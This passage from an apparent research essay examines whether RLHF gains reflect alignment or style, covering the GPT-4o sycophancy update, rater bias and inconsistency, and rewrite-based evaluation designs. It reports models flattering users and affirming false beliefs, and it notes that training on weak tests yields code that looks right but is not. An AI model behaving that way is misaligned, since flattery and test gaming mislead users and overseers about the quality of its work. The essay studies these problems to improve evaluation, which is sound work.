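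Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation, so it's not known whether people would also be better at judging the corrected model's mistakes. The programming experiment had a milder version of the same problem: roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that was hard to read. But its reward came from only two easy tests, and a real developer could plausibly end up with programs that look right but aren't by doing the same.

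### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

Raters can recognize a correct answer and still prefer one that flatters them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm what the user says or believes even when it is false or unwise. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025 and withdrew within days, after users complained that ChatGPT had become absurdly flattering.

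OpenAI normally tests a promising model with a small group of users, looking at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they use it. According to DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, good results from users persuaded OpenAI to release the update, although some of the company's own testers thought it seemed slightly "off". Those testers had been looking at tone and style, without specific instructions to look for sycophancy.

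OpenAI had also changed the training, adding a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT's users. The company believes that the update's changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened its main reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025). In its first statement about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI concedes that it focused too much on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

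This is one of the clearest cases of a subjective score rising while the answers got worse, although OpenAI's explanation gives no figures for either. The users who rated the answers and the users who complained may have had the same values. A thumbs-up records only a user's first reaction, and compliments that are pleasant in a single reply can become irritating or harmful after a week.

The best reply is that ordinary RLHF doesn't work this way. Chandna and colleagues accept that feedback from a product's users has led to misleading behavior in practice, but they distinguish it from the annotator feedback used in standard RLHF. Annotators are paid to follow guidelines and usually have no personal stake in the conversation, so they have less reason to reward flattery. On this view, the case is an argument against training on thumbs-up ratings, but not against most RLHF.

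The distinction is a good one, but annotators don't seem to be immune. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, summarize a study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found that people's choices in existing preference data tended to favor answers that matched the user's views. They also describe a proof by Shapira and colleagues of when such a bias makes a model more sycophantic. For a small amount of training, the condition is simple. Let $p$ be the share of answers in which the SFT model agrees with the user, and let $\bar r_{\text{agree}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{other}}$ be the average rewards for agreeing and for everything else. The exact solution to the RLHF objective then gives

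$$\text{change in } p \;\approx\; \frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}}-\bar r_{\text{other}}\big)$$

Agreement becomes more common whenever it earns a higher reward on average, even if the best single answer disagrees with the user. Suppose a model goes along with a user's mistake 30% of the time, agreeing earns 0.1 more reward, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The formula predicts a rise of 21 points, to 51%. The exact figure is 54% if the reward depends only on whether the model agrees. A reward gap of 0.1 corresponds to raters choosing the agreeable answer 52.5% of the time, a bias that a check on 100 pairs would probably miss.

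The same formula implies that RLHF reduces sycophancy if annotators penalize agreement with false claims strongly enough to make the gap negative. The GPT-4o update is consistent with this, since the model became more sycophantic after OpenAI weakened a reward signal that had helped limit flattery.

### Whether ratings reflect stable preferences

A more basic problem with ratings is that the rater may have no real preference to report. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) draws on decades of survey research showing that people readily answer questions on which they have no opinion. People also form opinions on the spot, influenced by a question's wording. If annotators do the same, some of what a reward model learns has nothing to do with what anyone values.

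Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who rated the same or similar material differently. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, they found 683 cases in which one annotator had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of these cases, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, the team compared individuals' ratings of three pairs of requests that meant the same thing but were worded differently. The same person's ratings were more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of these comparisons. One person rated the harm of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

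They also found that the less consistent half of PluriHarms' annotators rated requests an average of 13.2 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

This is good evidence that individual ratings are noisy, but weaker evidence about RLHF. Most reward models learn from choices between two answers, while PRISM's scores and PluriHarms' harm ratings are numbers on a scale. Someone whose idea of a "70" drifts during the day may still choose the same answer from a pair every time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers is often easier, and that preferences are probably stable when one answer is clearly better. The 18.6% figure also doesn't show that the remaining verdicts are more accurate. An annotator who rates nearly everything at 100 will look very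 consistent, which could produce the same link between consistency and high harm ratings.

The strongest objection to their conclusion is that random inconsistency mostly cancels out over a large dataset. Suppose a share $q$ of labels are coin flips and the rest follow a true preference, with probability $p$ of choosing the better answer. The data then show

$$p' = (1-q)\,p + \frac{q}{2}$$

If the true preference is 73% and a fifth of the labels are random, $p'$ is about 68%. The reward gap shrinks from 1 to about 0.78, but the better answer still gets the higher reward. More data would make the estimate of this gap more precise, and a lower $\beta$ would make up for its smaller size. If the original labels had been mostly noise, it would be hard to explain why InstructGPT also did well with labelers who had produced none of its training data.

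Averaging doesn't remove errors that lean in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues' reply to the objection relies on inconsistent annotators giving lower harm ratings, which more labels of the same kind wouldn't correct. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that annotators working under the same stressful conditions might also develop a shared error, such as favoring more comforting answers. They have a plan for testing this but no data yet. Ghafouri and colleagues haven't tested whether removing inconsistent annotators improves the reward model, so it isn't known how much these errors affect a finished chat model.

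## A comparison that separates alignment from style

An experiment can separate alignment from style by changing an answer's style while keeping its content, and then changing its content while keeping its style. Researchers have tried many parts of such an experiment separately, and their results suggest how to combine them.

### What counts as an alignment gain

An alignment gain here is an improvement in how well an answer serves the user that remains when both answers have the same style. Feuer and colleagues define one model as better aligned than another if it does better on objective tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety, so no judge is needed. But under their definition it is unclear whether a model is better aligned if it improves on two of these and stays level on the third, and the definition leaves out help that no test measures.

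Suppose someone asks how to relight a boiler. The SFT model gives the right steps in 400 words, and the RLHF model gives the same steps in 120. The shorter answer is easier to use. But if a condensed version of the SFT answer works just as well, the benefit comes from brevity and is a gain in style under the definition, though a useful one. It would be an alignment gain if the RLHF model wrote less because it left out advice that didn't apply to this boiler, since choosing what to leave out is a matter of content.

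Suppose both models get a step wrong, and the RLHF model adds friendly reassurance. Users may like its answer more, but the boiler still won't light, so there is no alignment gain. Alignment may even get worse if the reassurance makes people less likely to check the instructions. The definition is least convincing when tone is the point of the answer, as when someone asks for comfort after a death. Evaluators should probably report results for such prompts separately.

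A model judge could easily get both boiler cases wrong. In tests by Feuer and colleagues, the judge lowered scores far more for brevity than for a factual error.

### The design

1. Train two models from the same base model. One gets the best SFT the team can manage, including SFT on the preferred answers from the preference data, so that both models learn from the same good examples. The other gets SFT and then RLHF.
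2. Collect several hundred prompts that neither model saw in training. Experts write a short list of yes-or-no requirements for each prompt before anyone sees an answer.
3. Generate an answer to each prompt from both models, with the same settings.
4. Have another model rewrite the SFT answers in the RLHF model's style and the RLHF answers in the SFT model's style, without changing the content. Then have it rewrite each answer back.
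5. Ask several judges to compare every version with the same opponent's answers. None of the judges should have supplied training data or preferences, or be closely related to a model that did.
6. Remove the formatting and have graders check each answer against the requirements, without knowing which model or version it came from.
7. Give the different versions to people who have a task to do, and measure how well they do it.

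The team should pick the SFT-only model for its own performance, not as a starting point for RLHF.

### Swapping the styles

Step 4 is the key control. In an invented example, the SFT model beats the opponent in 15% of comparisons and the RLHF model in 31%. The SFT answers rewritten in the RLHF style win 24%. Style then accounts for 9 points of the 16-point gap, and the other 7 come from something the rewriter couldn't supply, such as more accurate content.

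The reverse control should give a similar result. If the RLHF answers win 25% of the time when rewritten in the SFT style, removing the style has lowered their win rate by only 6 points, not 9. One likely reason is that the rewriter also makes unrequested improvements, such as fixing typos. This raises the score of any rewritten answer, so style looks more important in the first comparison and less important in the reverse.

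Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, offer a correction, which is to rewrite every answer twice. They developed it to measure what reward models respond to, but it also works with a judge that compares two answers. If $\text{Re}(y,s)$ is answer $y$ rewritten in style $s$, and $R$ is the score, the effect of style on an SFT answer is

$$R\big(\text{Re}(y,\text{RLHF})\big) - R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,\text{RLHF}),\text{SFT})\big)$$

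The original answer has dropped out. Both remaining versions have been through the rewriter, so its polish should cancel.

They tested this on film reviews by measuring the effect of starting with a vowel, which shouldn't matter. They added typos only to the reviews that started with one. One such review received a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. A single rewrite therefore suggests that the opening vowel lowered the reward by 2 points. When GPT-4o restored the vowel, the reward stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. Across the dataset, the error from single rewrites grew as the team added more typos, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero.

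In the invented example, rewriting everything might give these win rates:

| Content | SFT style | RLHF style |
|---|---|---|
| From the SFT model | 18% (rewritten twice) | 24% (rewritten once) |
| From the RLHF model | 25% (rewritten once) | 33% (rewritten twice) |

Style now accounts for 6 points of the 15-point difference with the SFT model's content and 8 with the RLHF model's. Content accounts for the remaining 9 or 7. The two estimates needn't match, because a good layout may help a good answer more than a poor one. The split also depends on the scale. Style's original 9 points were 56% of the gain in win rate, but 62% of the gain in log-odds, the scale that the Bradley–Terry formula uses.

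The correction assumes that the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to that of the feature under study. The first assumption is doubtful when the feature is length. A rewriter that has to turn 150 words into 400 may invent details or add padding, while one that has to turn 400 into 150 may drop something useful. Graders should therefore check the rewritten answers against the same requirements as the originals. If a restyled SFT answer meets more requirements than the original did, the rewriter has changed its content.

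Reber and colleagues' results also weaken part of the case against RLHF. For several leading reward models, the estimated effect of length was much smaller with double rewrites than in simple comparisons of long and short answers. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the apparent length bias may come from other differences between those answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues made their pairs with the same method, and their reward models scored the wordier version higher 60.1% of the time, compared with 89.5% for the more structured version. Length bias therefore does exist, but it may be weaker than simple counts suggest. The method is also cheap, at about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

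### What rewriting studies have found

Rewriting can also show that style is not the main cause of a judge's errors. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a test of how well models grade students' mathematics, reports on 72 solutions that a judge had misgraded by at least two points. After the solutions were rewritten in a standard format with the same reasoning, 88.9% were still misgraded by at least two points, so the students' untidy presentation was evidently not the main problem.

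A judge can also ignore style because it is insensitive to most differences. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model write 15 versions of each of 600 scientific ideas. Some changed only the style, for example by making the claims grander. Others removed the substance, added a logical flaw or supplied more substance. One was a plain paraphrase, to show how much rewriting alone affects the score. The judges gave the more substantial version a higher score in only 50.4% of pairs. This is poor, though not quite the same as guessing, because a tie counted as a failure. Ji and colleagues warn that a judge could get an excellent score for resisting style by giving every idea the same mark.

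The full experiment therefore also needs some pairs with the same style and a known difference in content. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), for example, uses GPT-4.1 to rewrite a model's natural response to a question into two versions that differ only in the answer they give. If a judge can't tell such versions apart, its verdict that restyled SFT responses equal RLHF responses is weak evidence that they do.

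Changing the whole style is also safer than changing one feature. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several related features, so correcting one can shift training pressure to the others. Similarly, an experiment that matched only length could miss a gain that came from headings or tone.

### Grading the content against a checklist

Checklists, also called rubrics, replace an overall impression with specific questions. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this helps, using 1,147 pairs of answers. It favors cases in which the worse answer looked better because it was much longer, more neatly formatted or more confident. Ordinary reward models and judges picked the better answer only about 40–50% of the time. Judges that first wrote their own checklist reached about 58%, and checklists written by people raised accuracy by a further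 27 points.

The human annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no items from the prompt, without seeing either answer, so they couldn't tailor the items to an answer they liked. They also included requirements that the prompt only implied, such as places to rest on a walking tour for elderly visitors. Models were good at checking explicit instructions but often missed implied ones, which is a good reason to have experts write the lists.

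Simple items work best. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and Tang (2026) found that a model agreed well with experts when it graded short science answers as right or wrong, but less well as the grading scale became finer. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that the order of the criteria and of the possible scores can also affect the result, though averaging over a few random orders removes much of the error.

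AI graders' agreement with experts is decent but limited, partly because experts disagree with each other. The largest set of comparisons comes from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a given criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. GPT-4.1's agreement with them was 0.709 on a scale where 1 is perfect (macro F1, which gives "met" and "not met" equal weight), about as good as the physicians' agreement with each other. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) closely reproduced this figure, at 0.707. For the Japanese version of the benchmark, *JHealthBench-L* (2026) reports that two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 items.

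Better prompts may reduce disagreement among physicians. In Borgohain and Mariathas' analysis, missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. But this explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so much of the disagreement would remain even with very clear prompts.

Results from law are similar. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026), a survey, lists a Chinese benchmark on which a judge's verdicts on individual items agreed with experts' well above chance (kappa of 0.59). *Rubricon* (2026) found that GPT-5 mini gave the same verdict on 97.2% of criteria when it graded the same answers repeatedly, but this consistency doesn't show that the verdicts were accurate, because a grader can repeat the same mistake.

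It is less clear whether checklists remove bias. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had inexpensive models grade answers to 24 exam questions. The answer being graded accounted for 95.6% of the variation in scores and the choice of judge for only 0.2%. The judges showed no sign of preferring long answers or models from their own family. But this result depended almost entirely on the official answer, and most chat prompts don't have one. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a study in which judges favored their own family even on fully objective criteria and passed wrong answers at rates of up to 50%. Using judges unrelated to the models being graded is therefore a sensible precaution, even with a good checklist.

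### Measuring what happens to the user

A checklist shows whether an answer contains what it should, but not whether it helps anyone. In the boiler example, the 400-word and 120-word answers would pass the same items. To find out whether the shorter one is more useful, the team would randomly assign each person one version and record whether they light the boiler, how long they take and how many mistakes they make. For advice, the team could measure whether people can spot an error in the answer, or whether they are still satisfied a week later.

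People should also test the restyled versions. If they do as well with the restyled SFT answer as with the RLHF answer, the benefit came from style. If neither helps them more than the original SFT answer, the extra wins reflect only what judges like.

Such trials are expensive because a team would need about 350 people for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 60% to 70%. The team might therefore run trials on a few common tasks and use checklists for the rest.

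### How many prompts are enough

Chance affects every win rate, because a different set of prompts would have given a slightly different result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error of a share $p$ measured on $n$ prompts:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

InternLM2-20B's AlpacaEval score rose from 8.0% to 21.8% after RLHF. If each of the 805 prompts counts as a win or a loss, the standard errors are about 0.96 and 1.46 points, and the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.96^2+1.46^2}$, or about 1.7. The 13.8-point gain is about eight times that, so chance can't explain it. The actual standard errors are probably smaller, because AlpacaEval averages probabilities, which vary less than plain wins and losses.

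Both checkpoints answered the same prompts, and Miller recommends using this. If some prompts are hard for both models, comparing them prompt by prompt removes that shared variation:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2-2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' scores. A correlation of 0.5 would lower the standard error of InternLM2's gain from 1.7 to 1.3.

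Splitting a gain into parts takes more data than detecting it. In the invented example, with 805 prompts and a correlation of 0.5, the 7 points left after restyling have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 10, so style doesn't account for the whole gain. But 805 prompts are too few to establish that style, at 9 points, contributed more than everything else, because the 2-point difference between the two parts has a margin of error of about 5 points.

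An 80-question benchmark supports much weaker claims than one with 805 prompts, because its standard errors are about 3.2 times larger. With 80 questions and no prompt-by-prompt comparison, the 9-point effect of restyling would have a standard error of about 6 and could easily be chance. MT-Bench has 80 questions, and the two turns of each don't count as separate tests because they belong to the same conversation. InternLM2-20B's MT-Bench rating rose from 7.3 to 7.9, but Cai and colleagues don't report how much the change varied between questions. The 0.6-point gain is probably real if the standard deviation of the change was 2 points, which gives a margin of error of about 0.4, but it could be chance if the standard deviation was 3 points, which gives a margin of about 0.7.

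The usual error bars are also slightly too narrow for small benchmarks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 questions and found that the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a formula that is more accurate for small samples. For a model that wins 6 of 80 comparisons, the usual interval runs from 1.7% to 13.3%, and the Wilson interval from 3.5% to 15.4%.

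### Why a small error bar says nothing about bias

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how a judge's mistakes shift a win rate, however many prompts there are. Let $\pi$ be the share of comparisons that people think the model should win, $q_1$ the judge's accuracy on those, and $q_0$ its accuracy on the ones the model should lose. The measured win rate is

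$$p = \pi q_1 + (1-\pi)(1-q_0)$$

Suppose people would give the SFT and RLHF models the same win rate, 20%. The judge agrees with 80% of the wins people would give the SFT model and 90% of the losses, so it reports a win rate of 24%. It is biased toward the RLHF model's style, so it agrees with 90% of that model's wins but only 75% of its losses, and reports 38%. With 805 prompts, this 14-point gap is six times its standard error, even though people would rate the models equally. Using a million prompts would make the standard error tiny without removing the gap.

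The choice of judge adds uncertainty that ordinary error bars leave out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analyzed a safety benchmark with three judges. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated score, and disagreements about particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Using three judges and three versions of the judging prompt, instead of one of each, cut the standard error by 49%. This strongly supports using several judges, but averaging can't remove a preference they all share.

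To detect a shared preference, the team needs human verdicts on a sample of the same comparisons. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses such a sample to estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$ and correct the score. The team should do this separately for each checkpoint, because RLHF may change how easily a model's answers mislead the judge. In Fiedler's example, a judge could distinguish right from wrong answers to biology questions much better for one model than for another. Applying the same correction to both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.
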